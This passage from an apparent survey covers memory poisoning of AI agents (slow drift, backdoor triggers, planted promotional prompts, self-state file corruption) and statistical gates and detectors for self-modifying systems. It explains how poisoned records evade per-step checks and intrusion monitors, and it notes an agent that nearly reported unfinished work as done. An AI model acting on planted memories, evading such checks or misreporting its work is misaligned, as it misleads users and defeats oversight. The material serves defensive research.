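*MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark, has a main collection of 93 task sequences with 802 sessions in total. The poison enters through one tool result in one marked session. In a harder version, the agent first works through a long history of ordinary conversations, so its memory is already full of legitimate material when the poison arrives.

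### Attacks that take effect later

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina studied how such attacks develop over time, using 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They sorted the attacks into chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could escape tests that checked each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks looked less worrying at one step than at the step before but later succeeded, so a reassuring result partway through did not mean the attack had failed. The Regina researcher described the work in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished.

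Slow drift can get past any rule that limits the size of each change. If the warehouse agent accepts a new delivery time only when it is within a day of the old one, an attacker can still bring 9 days down to 2 in seven steps. Checking the notes against a log of raw observations, as Lam and colleagues propose in their SSGM framework, would not help if the log contains the seven false documents.

According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access, and simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are. The study's evidence is about when an attack becomes visible. Neither article gives success rates for the four types, so the study can't settle the argument about MINJA.

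### What has happened outside research

The clearest evidence of real use comes from companies promoting themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found emailed links containing 50 different prompts meant to make AI assistants remember a company favourably, usually as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and some tools for making such links were freely available.

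The links typically sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and remember the company. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they altered an assistant's memory. It reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

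A belief about whether to trust a source can do more damage than a single false fact, because it affects how the assistant judges everything from that source. Microsoft points out that many of the promoted sites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust what strangers post there.

Most other evidence comes from demonstrations and simulations. The Russian report describes a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock. Outside content inserted malicious instructions into the agent's summary of a session, and the instructions carried over into later sessions. The test shows that the attack works on a commercial platform, but not that criminals are using it.

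### When the agent has permission to write

An attacker who controls an agent's decisions can make it corrupt its own files directly. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026; a different team from the two Chen teams cited earlier) asked how much an operating system can do about this. They studied agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files, which the researchers call the agent's self-state.

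The study assumes that the attacker has already taken over the agent's decisions, for instance through prompt injection, but has no other access to the computer. The operating system, the monitoring tools and their storage remain trustworthy. The study does not cover attacks on the model's weights.

The central difficulty is that the agent needs permission to change these files in order to learn, and a compromised agent uses the same permission. Let x be a change to a file and π(x) what a particular defence can observe about it, such as which account made it, which file it affected, what kind of operation it was and how the file's size changed. If a is an attack, ℓ is a legitimate update, and

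π(a) = π(ℓ)

then a defence that relies only on π must treat the two alike. Suppose the agent's memory file contains "Supplier A delivers in 9 days". An attack changes the 9 to a 2. If Supplier A really opens a faster depot, a legitimate update makes exactly the same change. The account, file, operation and size are identical. In this case even reading the new text would not help, because the difference lies in what Supplier A actually does.

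The researchers describe possible attacks along four axes:

| Axis | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Target | Memory, instructions or configuration |
| Mechanism | Changing content, adding it, deleting it, or making a file unreadable |
| Size of the edit | A whole file, a large passage, about a line, or at most 4 bytes |
| Timing | A single edit, edits during busy periods, edits during quiet periods, or many small edits over a long time |

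Making a file unreadable leaves its content intact, but some agents treat the file as missing and carry on without it. With a single edit, only 23 combinations of target, mechanism and size are possible, which the team expanded into 43 concrete operations. The experiments did not cover the other timings, so they provide no evidence about the slow drift that the Calgary study describes.

To see what legitimate changes look like, the team ran an agent on four workloads. Per session, the agent changed an average of 0.15 self-state items when solving programming exercises, 0.83 when answering research questions, 2.09 when carrying out operations tasks that included configuring itself, and 0.74 when doing general office work. A defence that hardly affects a programming agent could therefore severely impair an operations agent.

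The researchers compared these runs with 55 attacks. In 35 of the attacks, planted content led the model to make a lasting change to its own files. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly under the agent's account, to test what the operating system can do once the agent is compromised.

### What the operating system can prevent, detect and restore

The team tried to protect one memory file against six ways of changing or removing it. Marking the file read-only stopped three. Giving ownership of the read-only file to the administrator stopped a fourth, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Three stronger controls (a flag that makes a file unchangeable and the Linux security tools AppArmor and Landlock) stopped all six. But they also blocked an update that the operator had approved, so none of the controls stopped every attack while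 still letting the agent learn.

Detection had a similar problem. The table shows how many attacks each method caught, out of those it could assess, and how many legitimate runs it wrongly flagged.

| Method | What it examines | Attacks caught | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Whether a file has changed | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Fixed rules about file changes | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
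| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Graphs of which process touched which file | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical baseline, all workloads together | Size and timing of edits | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
| Statistical baseline, one per workload | Size and timing of edits | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree (CART) | Size, timing and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

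AIDE compares file fingerprints, among other properties. The agent changed its own files in 32 of the 60 legitimate runs, and AIDE flagged exactly those 32, so it flagged learning as reliably as attacks. STIDE caught everything but also raised an alarm in 26 of the 28 runs in which the agent changed nothing.

The decision tree caught 27% of the 55 attacks. It seems the most selective, but it could assess only the 23 attacks that involved a measurable edit. If an agent completed 10,000 runs and 10 were attacks in the same mix as in the test, the tree would catch about 3 and raise about 500 false alarms. These estimates are rough because the 60 legitimate runs come from only 20 different tasks. The 95% interval for the tree's false-alarm rate is 0 to 13%.

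The operating system identified the changed file and traced the change to the agent in all 21 attacks and all 21 matching clean runs. When the planted content came from a file, it could also link the agent's reading of that file to the later edit in 12 of 13 attacks. But it found the same link in all 13 matching clean runs, because the agent normally learns by reading something and then updating a note.

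In a further test, backups restored the files after all eight kinds of corruption, as long as the agent's account could not reach the backups. If the account owned the backups, an attack could destroy them along with the files. Each restoration in the main test also discarded the one legitimate update the team had made since the backup.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system has most of the tools it needs but lacks the context to use them selectively. They suggest making each update to the agent's files a separate decision, for example by having a trusted program write them or by allowing changes only during a set phase. They have not built or tested this. The study is a preprint and covers one agent program on Linux, so its rates may not apply to other systems. The problem of shared permission should still arise wherever an agent writes its own notes.

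### Guarding the point of entry

A defence can also act earlier, before the agent saves outside content as a record. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that existing filters against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. A false delivery time, for example, contains no command for such a filter to recognise. Another approach is to look for memories whose reasoning disagrees with that of similar ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this can't work in a store of plain facts, since "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" has no reasoning to compare. Removing duplicates helps against crude attacks, such as an earlier one the same paper criticises, which worked only if the agent saved the same content hundreds of times.

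Source labels record where each claim came from, so the agent can treat a claim from a web page differently from one it measured. They take little storage, but the agent has to keep them every time it summarizes its records, and they help only when they correlate with whether claims are true, as the experiments with append-only stores showed. A label can also name the wrong source. In the Microsoft example, the request in the promotional links reached the assistant through the user's own input box, so a simple label would have attributed it to the user.

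An agent that ignores everything labeled as coming from outside also loses true information. Suppose it reads 1,000 outside claims in a month, of which 10 are planted falsehoods and the rest are true. If it rejects them all, it keeps out 10 falsehoods but loses 990 facts. A filter that rejects 90% of the planted claims and 10% of the true ones keeps out 9 falsehoods and loses 99 facts. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for payment details but not for product descriptions, so a single threshold for everything the agent stores makes little sense.

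Sunil and colleagues propose combining several signals into a trust score for the agent's inputs and outputs. Their second defence, used when the agent retrieves memories, takes trust into account, gives less weight to older records and filters out suspicious patterns. A planted record would gradually lose influence as it aged, but so would a true one, such as the record of the only delivery from Supplier A that anyone timed.

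A stricter approach limits what untrusted content can change. An agent could let a web page add an observation to its notes but never change its instructions, its configuration or its list of trusted sources. This would stop an outsider from planting a lasting instruction. It would hardly affect a programming agent, which rarely changes its own files, but an operations agent that must adjust its settings in response to what it reads could no longer do part of its job. The limit also wouldn't keep false facts out of the agent's notes. *DriftGuard* describes an attack that disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tools an agent chooses.

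The MINJA paper recommends separating memories and authenticating users more strictly. If each user has a separate store, one user's exchanges can't mislead another. The drawback is that the agent can't use what it learns from one user to help the others. If one warehouse manager tells the agent that Supplier A takes 9 days, it will keep making the old mistake for every other manager until each has corrected it.

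The AI can ask the user to confirm new records, so that a person checks outside content before it is stored. If it asks about every changed item, someone who runs 20 operations sessions a day would get about 40 requests, and would probably soon approve them without reading. Many users also don't know whether a record is correct. The warehouse manager can easily confirm a preference for morning deliveries, but would have to call Supplier A to confirm its delivery time. Asking only when a new record contradicts an old one saves effort, but it would miss a false first note about a new supplier, because there is no earlier record to contradict.

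Where an authoritative source exists, the agent can consult it instead of relying on its notes. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora, Menon and Wang trained an attacker against an assistant that could consult such sources. The attacker became good at getting false records stored and retrieved, but had difficulty fully controlling the assistant's behaviour. Checking a source again takes time and money, and it removes part of the reason for having a memory. It works better for facts the agent can look up again, such as delivery times, than for facts it can observe only once.

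Attackers can also target defences that learn. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a security system that writes its own rules after observing harmful behaviour. The system observes a real attack and writes a rule that keeps blocking such attacks but also causes a lasting loss of service. The attacker does this without planting a rule or altering a record. In the warehouse, an agent that once received a fraudulent invoice by email might decide to reject all emailed invoices. The rule would stop the next fraud but also stop the warehouse from paying Supplier A.

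## Testing a change before it takes effect

Planted falsehoods, careless summaries and bad weight edits can do lasting harm only once the system adopts them, so a designer can try to stop them all by requiring every change to pass a test first. The test may be anything from a mathematical proof to a rerun of old tasks.

### Demanding a proof

The strictest test, which exists only in theory, requires a program to prove that a rewrite is worth making before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that approves rewrites.

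The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world, for instance by placing orders. The other searches for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The usual measure of utility is the expected sum of all future rewards:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the current step and T is the end of the machine's life. If the machine leaves its program alone, it continues searching, so the proof must also show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one.

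Every proof starts from axioms, and Schmidhuber's cover the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, and the environment. An engineer can state the first two exactly, having built them, but the axioms about the environment may be false. Suppose they include "Supplier A delivers in 2 days" when delivery actually takes 9. The warehouse agent could then validly prove that cutting the reorder level from 90 units to 20 raises its expected utility, on the grounds that it saves storage and loses no sales.

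Weaker axioms are less likely to be false. Schmidhuber allows an axiom that assumes only that the environment follows some unknown computable probability distribution. But the less the axioms assume, the less the machine can prove, and it has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber argues that humans can't do much either where no proof exists, but people often improve things without proof. A manager who has timed ten deliveries can't prove anything about the eleventh, yet has good reason to change the reorder level.

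Practical systems therefore rely on measurement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) makes the substitution explicit by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement.

### One generation of SelfWrite

SelfWrite, the system that Zhang and Li presented in November 2026, uses such a gate for edits to a model's weights. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, goes through four steps in each generation:

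1. It answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each, and can then read its own answers and reasoning.
2. In eight separate sessions, it writes a program that edits its weights. A typical program averages a layer's internal signals over problems the model got wrong, does the same for problems it got right, and removes the direction in which the two averages differ from the layer's output. No matrix may change by more than a tenth of its size.
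3. A grader tests all eight edited models on a fixed gate set of 500 other problems, again with four answers each, and compares them with the current model. The model never sees these problems.
4. If the best of the eight beats the current model, the system merges that edit into the weights, and the edited model begins the next generation. Otherwise nothing changes.

The grader matches answers by fixed rules, so the model's assessment of its own edit doesn't affect the grade. This avoids the correlated errors that make self-grading unreliable.

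Accuracy on the gate set began at 73.95%. The first four generations added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, bringing it to 76.45%. The fifth added nothing, so under the acceptance rule the fourth generation's model is the final one. On a separate test set of 500 problems not used to choose edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

### Whether the gains are more than luck

With 500 problems and four answers each, a gain of 0.10 points is two extra correct answers out of 2,000. SelfWrite calculates a 95% interval for every candidate and shows it to later editing sessions, but Zhang and Li don't publish these intervals. The gate doesn't use them either, and accepts any gain above zero.

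Their other figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. On the test set, the original model got 76.3% of its attempts right and solved 82.6% of the problems at least once in four attempts. This gap suggests that it solved perhaps 15 to 20% of the problems on some attempts but not others. If so, random sampling alone would make its score vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and the difference between two models' scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

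Choosing the best of eight candidates biases its measured gain upward. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If all eight edits had no effect, the best would still appear to gain about 0.6 points. The gains of 0.10 and 0.50 are smaller than this, and 0.70 is barely larger. Even a gain of 1.20 would occur by chance in roughly one generation in ten.

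The total gain of 2.50 points is more convincing, because forty useless edits, eight in each of five generations, would raise the best score by only about 0.9 points by chance. The test set gives better evidence because the system didn't use it to choose anything. The gain there was 1.45 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.6 if the only noise is in the model's answers. The interval is wider if the edits help with some kinds of problem and hurt with others. SelfWrite probably improved the model slightly, but there is little evidence that any particular edit helped. The work is a preprint that nobody has independently replicated.

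All these problems come from one mathematics collection, so an edit could erase everything the model knows about suppliers and still pass, just as the GLUE language tests missed damage to neighbouring facts. Zhang and Li leave editing across several domains to future work.

### Counting what a change breaks

SelfWrite's gate also uses only the average score, so an edit that fixes 30 problems but breaks 20 that the model could already solve does as well as one that fixes 10 and breaks none.

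*GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits the harness of an agent whose weights stay fixed. Before each task, a language model turns the instructions into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. Afterwards, software checks the requirements it can test, such as whether the code ran, and a model grades the rest. The system counts requirements that the latest edit broke separately from those the agent has never met, and gives the broken ones higher priority for repair.

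The gate accepts a new harness only if

average gain > total loss on the tasks that got worse / number of tasks

If H is the total improvement on some tasks and L the total loss on others, the average gain across n tasks is (H − L)/n, so the rule requires H > 2L. Suppose an edit to the warehouse agent's rules improves three of ten tasks by 20 points each. If another task loses 40 points, the average still rises by 2 points, but the edit fails because 60 is less than 2 × 40. With a loss of 25 points, it would pass. Another setting limits how many tasks may get worse. When only a few do, the system can try once to narrow the new rule by adding a condition, such as limiting it to small orders.

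GUARD was the only method tested whose average accuracy never fell on the Drift Gauntlet, the benchmark by Chen, Huang and colleagues on which prompt edits had overwritten earlier rules. The benchmark has 12 blocks of tasks in four sequences, and the rival methods' average accuracy fell after 3 to 8 of those blocks. GUARD's gate let edits take effect in 9 blocks and rejected them in the other 3. GUARD finished at 73.2%, compared with 69.9% for the unedited agent and 72.4% for the best rival, which it beat by about three tasks in 360. GUARD also protects old rules from new ones by showing the agent only the rules for the tools at hand, but a version without this feature also forgot nothing it had learned.

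In a separate test across five office domains, GUARD scored 66.5% with the gate and 56.1% without it, while the unedited agent scored 65.8%. The gate helped there almost entirely by preventing edits that would have made the agent worse.

On the benchmarks where the gate reran tasks, none of the 19 edits it promoted left the agent scoring below its unedited version on held-out tasks. However, an edit could have undone some of an earlier edit's gain and still left the agent above its starting point. The mathematical guarantee covers only the system's own checklist score on the tasks in the gate, and Zhang and colleagues rely on experiments for everything else. A checklist built from the instructions would also miss a false delivery time, since nothing in the instructions contradicts it.

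*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that separates the tasks used to suggest a change from those used to judge it. The researchers divided 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop into three groups. A fixed second agent studied failures on 16 tasks and wrote changes to the first agent's memory. The gate that judged these changes reran 12 other tasks, some of which the agent could already solve. The researchers set aside the remaining 86 until the end. The agent can't edit the gate (a later section covers systems that can edit theirs).

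In one run, the success rate on the 86 tasks rose from 54.1% to 71.5% after two accepted updates, a gain of 17.4 points with a 95% interval of 10.5 to 24.4. By the end of the run, the success rate had fallen to 63.4%. The gate seems to have accepted a harmful change, although two runs with the same memory could differ by about 7 points.

The team also counted how often accepted updates broke something the agent had reliably solved. This happened in 4 of 42 cases (9.5%), while rerunning an unchanged memory appeared to break 25.9%. The updates look safer than no update only because the gate selected them using these same tasks, which favoured updates that happened to do well on them. The comparison mainly shows how much the results vary by chance.

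### Checking a single fact

Rerunning old tasks shows whether a change helps overall, but an agent can often check a single fact directly. In Recuris, the agent's record of a goal changes from "pending" to "done" only when a tool's response confirms that the goal was met. In one case, the agent was about to tell a customer that it had handled a request, but the check showed that it had never taken the necessary action. In the warehouse, an agent could likewise mark a delivery time as confirmed only when the goods-received log supports it.

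The timing of such checks matters. On airline tasks, removing a review that took place before each action cut success by 13.5 points. A check on the agent's claims after the action rejected 172 false reports of completion, but removing it made no measurable difference, because the action had already changed the customer's booking or order. Lin's CARE gate also came too late.

### How many questions a gate needs

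Suppose a gate tests a change on 500 questions chosen at random from everything the system knows, and the change breaks none of the answers. If the change had damaged a share d of that knowledge, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − d)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives d = 0.6%, so at 95% confidence, a perfect result is still compatible with damage to 6 facts in every thousand. For n questions, the limit is about 3/n. By the same calculation, GUARD's 19 promotions without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

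Small losses of knowledge add up over many changes. If each accepted change destroys 0.1% of what remains, the system keeps 90% of its knowledge after 100 changes but only 37% after 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A gate with 500 random questions would record no failures for 61% of such changes. To be confident of keeping 90% after 1,000 changes, an engineer would have to verify that each change destroys no more than about 0.01%, which requires about 28,000 random questions without a failure.

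Comparing the system with an early saved version makes gradual loss easier to see. After 100 changes that each destroy 0.1% of its knowledge, about 48 of the 500 answers would be wrong, although hardly any single change would have broken more than one or two.

It also helps to include questions about facts related to the change. Suppose a model knows a million facts, of which 1,000 concern suppliers, and an edit to Supplier A's delivery time damages many of the others. A test of 500 random questions has a 61% chance of including none about suppliers. Fifty extra questions about other suppliers would expose the damage and add little to the test. Random questions are still necessary to find damage that nobody expects.

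### How reuse wears out a gate

A fixed set of gate questions becomes less informative each time the system uses it. Edits that happen to suit those questions survive and later edits build on them, so the score rises faster than real ability. This can happen even if the system never reads the questions. Besides its verdicts, SelfWrite gives later editing sessions the numbers of the gate problems that each candidate fixed or broke.

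Researchers can make a test set less reliable in the same way, by reusing it. On a benchmark of 43 calendar tasks, GUARD scored 80.8%, compared with 74.5% for the best rival. The 80.8% came from the last of five configurations the team tried on those tasks. The five averaged 77.1%, which is a fairer estimate, and all of them beat the rival.

The simplest remedy is to use new questions. The warehouse agent gets them without extra work, since next week's deliveries can't have influenced this week's notes. When new questions are hard to get, designers can reveal only whether a change passed, keep a final test set that the gate never uses, or require stronger evidence from old questions.

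Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, take the last approach. Their gate, TRUST, works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each question by

1 + η(Y − u)/u

Y is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, 0 if only the old one does, and ½ if they do equally well. The stake η is the fraction of the wealth at risk, and u is the break-even value, normally ½. With η = 0.5, a win raises the wealth by half, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the new version is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore accept a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses, and it doesn't have to fix the number of questions in advance.

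To correct for reuse, TRUST raises u when the next question is likely to be an old one. At u = 0.55, every tie reduces the wealth by 4.5%, and 50 ties reduce it to a tenth, so the new version must win more often to pass. But the designer has to choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the bias from reuse, which nobody can observe directly.

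Even with fresh questions, testing many changes can let useless ones through. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, 100 of them will produce five false acceptances on average. Gates differ in how they limit this risk. The table applies the same bets to all three methods, with a 5% limit and 100 proposed changes.

| Gate | What the 5% limit applies to | Wins in a row needed to accept a change |
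|---|---|---|
| PACE | Each decision on its own | 8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | The chance of ever accepting a useless change | 19 |
| TRUST | The expected share of accepted changes that do harm | 19 at first, 14 after nine acceptances |

TRUST becomes more lenient as it accepts more changes, because one bad change is a smaller share of ten accepted changes than of two. *PACE* (2026) argues against correcting across rounds at all. In its experiments, a variant that made this correction was sometimes too cautious to accept the one real improvement.

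Gao and colleagues report that the correction need not have such a large drawback. Across three benchmarks and two models, when a gate accepted any update that raised the score, an average of 45.6% of the accepted updates made the agent worse. With the TRUST gate, the figure was 2.8%, and the agents also ended with higher scores than under the other statistical gates. However, TRUST lets the designer tolerate a small loss per change, and these losses can add up. With a tolerance of one point, ten changes that each lose 0.9 points would lose 9 points in total, yet none would count as an error.

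Recording what each change is supposed to do can strengthen the evidence from testing it. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Yu, Xia and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Recuris) have an agent write down the reason for each edit and the tasks it should fix before testing it, then add the result. An edit that fixes three of 50 failed tasks may have done so by luck, but luck is a poor explanation if the agent named those three beforehand, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three tasks from 50. In ten paired coding runs, agents that continued improving with this record finished 2.36 points higher on average than agents without it (p = 0.003). The experiment tests the whole record, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

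The same study found that edits that pass a gate with one model may fail it with another. A harness tuned for Claude Opus 5.5 on office tasks scored 68.4% when first run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, below the 73.9% of the original, untuned harness. After further tuning for Gemini, it reached 84.8% with the record of past edits and 73.4% without it. Edits that passed earlier therefore need testing again when the model changes.

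### When a gate refuses good changes

Refusing a true update leaves the system with an outdated belief. The Recuris gate refused a change that later proved useful. On the 12 gate tasks, the change gained 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of −8.3 to 22.9. On the 86 held-out tasks, it gained 11.9 points, with an interval of 4.7 to 19.2. All 18 changes the gate refused had intervals that included zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can't separate good changes from bad ones with so few tasks.

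They also ran the system without enforcing this part of the gate. It accepted three changes that had repaired the failures they were written for, including two that the gate would have refused. All three versions scored between 14.5 and 18 points above the starting memory on the held-out tasks. This was only one run, and the proposals came from a capable agent that had studied real failures, so the result can't be assumed to hold for an attacker's proposals. Adding gate tasks would have helped more than changing the threshold, although halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks.

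How strict the test for a change should be depends on the costs of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. Suppose the warehouse's note lists Supplier A's delivery time as 9 days, a lost sale costs 9 euros, and storing one surplus unit costs 1 euro per order. The agent then reads on a web page that delivery takes 2 days. If it accepts this claim and the claim is false, it loses 70 sales per order, which costs 630 euros. If it rejects the claim and the claim is true, it stores 70 surplus units, which costs 70 euros. The agent should therefore accept the claim only if the probability that it is true exceeds 630/(630 + 70), or 90%.

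Now suppose the page gives a delivery time of 12 days. Refusing this claim if it is true would lose 30 sales, or 270 euros, while accepting it if it is false would cost 30 euros in storage. The agent should therefore accept the claim if its probability exceeds 10%. A single threshold for all changes to delivery times would be too lax for one claim or too strict for the other.

The agent can also delay the decision. If Supplier A delivers once a fortnight, a gate that requires eight confirming deliveries will keep an outdated delivery time for 16 weeks, while a phone call might settle it in a day. The call is also a better test than checking whether the change agrees with existing notes, a check that blocked corrections when most of the stored notes were already false. Until the agent knows the delivery time, it can order as if delivery took 12 days, because that assumption would do less harm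 if wrong.

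## Finding corruption that has already got in

A gate tests a change only once, and some errors never pass through a gate. The warehouse's demand figure went out of date without any edit, and a planted note may look harmless when the agent saves it. To find such errors, somebody has to examine what the system has already stored. There are six main ways to do this, illustrated here with the false note "Supplier A delivers in 2 days".

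| Detector | What it requires | Whether it finds the false delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probe set | Questions with answers from outside the system | Only if one of the questions depends on it |
| Planted records | Records whose correct content is on file elsewhere | No, but it shows how fast similar records go bad |
| Contradiction search | Another record that disagrees | Only if a record of the 9-day delivery survives |
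| Drift measure | Usually an earlier version of the text or weights | At most as a change, without showing that it is false |
| Failed prediction | A forecast and its outcome | Yes, after the first late delivery |
| Fresh observation | Access to the supplier or the delivery log | Yes, possibly before any loss |

### Asking the same questions again

If engineers run the same probe set on the system every week, they can learn when an answer went wrong. Suppose the agent answers "9 days" one week and "2 days" the next, after 1,000 edits. An engineer with saved versions can test the one from halfway through to see which half contains the bad edit, then repeat the process on that half. The engineer can find the edit in about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The same method works for changes to the model's weights.

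However, a random set of 200 questions about 10,000 separate records has only a 2% chance of including the delivery time. Even a question about the delivery time won't expose the error if an engineer copied the expected answers from the agent's own notes.

The wording of the questions makes a large difference. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier memory invalid without explicitly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers hid both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and tested each scenario with three kinds of question. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored as follows:

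| Question | New information about the same fact | New information about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still cycle to work?") | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact ("Since the user cycles daily, plan the bike's maintenance") | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither ("Suggest a commute plan for this week") | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so later ones may do better. The gap between the first two rows shows that a model can identify a fact as out of date and still act on it when a request is based on it. The warehouse's probe set should therefore include requests that depend on the delivery time, including some that contain the wrong figure.

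### Planting records with known content

Engineers can also estimate how often the agent corrupts its notes by adding test records. Suppose they store 100 notes about invented suppliers, keep exact copies where the agent can't reach them, and compare the two a month later. If 8 notes have changed their meaning, the agent's rewriting probably damages between 4 and 15% of such notes a month. This test can't find the corruption in the delivery note, because nobody has a correct copy of it. The estimate could also be wrong for real suppliers if the agent rewrites their notes more often than the invented ones, which it never uses.

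Engineers can plant errors to measure how well a detector works. If they plant 50 false notes and the detector finds 45, its catch rate is about 90%. The rate for real errors will be lower if they are harder to spot, as they would be if an attacker had written them to look plausible. The engineers have to remove the planted notes before the agent builds on them.

### Looking for contradictions

A store of 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs, so a contradiction search usually compares only records on the same subject. It can find the false delivery time if the store still contains "Order 4417 took 9 days". But the agent may have dropped that order when it summarised its notes, leaving no contradiction to find. Even if the order survives, three other notes may repeat the mistake. A search that keeps the majority version would then remove the only true record, much as the consistency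 gate tested by Chen and colleagues blocked corrections in a mostly false store.

Contradictions that require some inference are harder still. For example, "Supplier A has closed its local depot" casts doubt on two-day delivery without mentioning a delivery time. Chao and colleagues studied how LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested, handled new evidence of this kind. It retrieved the old entry for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, or about 2% of all the outdated entries.

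When new information arrives, the researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, looks for old entries in related areas of the user's life, since moving house, for example, may change a commute. It then keeps, replaces or retires each entry, or marks the matter as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains were largest on questions that assumed the old fact or asked about it directly. On requests that mentioned neither fact, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

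Finding the correction doesn't help much if the old record stays in use beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models got every question right when the statements were the current answer and three unrelated facts. When the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated facts, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every mistake was the outdated answer.

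This test may exaggerate the effect, because the "new" facts were invented (for example, that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*) and the old ones often matched what the models had learned in training. A model wouldn't have learned Supplier A's delivery time in training. Still, the simplest precaution is to stop showing the agent "2 days" once someone has established that the correct figure is 9.

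### Measuring change in text and weights

A drift measure compares the system with an earlier version of itself. For text, the embedding measure that Lam and colleagues propose could barely register a change from "9 days" to "2 days". An engineer who has the original model can subtract its weights from the current ones and see every edit. But a model that learns through its weights changes them all the time, and the difference doesn't show which changes are false. Spectral measures can show that repeated edits have rotated a weight matrix's strongest directions, which is a sign of general damage but is little help in judging any one fact.

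Researchers have also tried to detect edits without the original model to compare against. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a small classifier that uses a model's internal signals and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. ROME, the method that writes one fact at a time, tends to make a model unusually confident in the new answer, which makes the edit easier to detect. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of edits found with the share of alarms that are right, was 98% for ROME edits to GPT-J. It was only 54% for edits to GPT-2 XL with another method, MEND, when random guessing would score about 50%. The engineer also has to know the editing method and supply a list of facts to test. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also reports that a light classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits.

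Youssef, Zhao and colleagues removed the need for a list in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025). Using 600 matrices, each with one known edit, they trained another part of the model to produce the edited answer from the matrix alone. On new ROME edits, the trained model did this 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. In the warehouse, such a tool might output "2 days" even though nobody had asked about Supplier A.

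They also found a way to tell whether a matrix contains an edit at all. A ROME edit tends to end up among the strongest parts of the matrix, so removing those parts one after another changes an edited model's output more than an unedited one's. Across 16 versions of the matrix, an edited GPT-J continued a random text in 2.46 different ways on average, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.84 compared with 1.36. An edit made with REVIVE, which keeps changes out of the strongest directions, would probably leave less of this trace.

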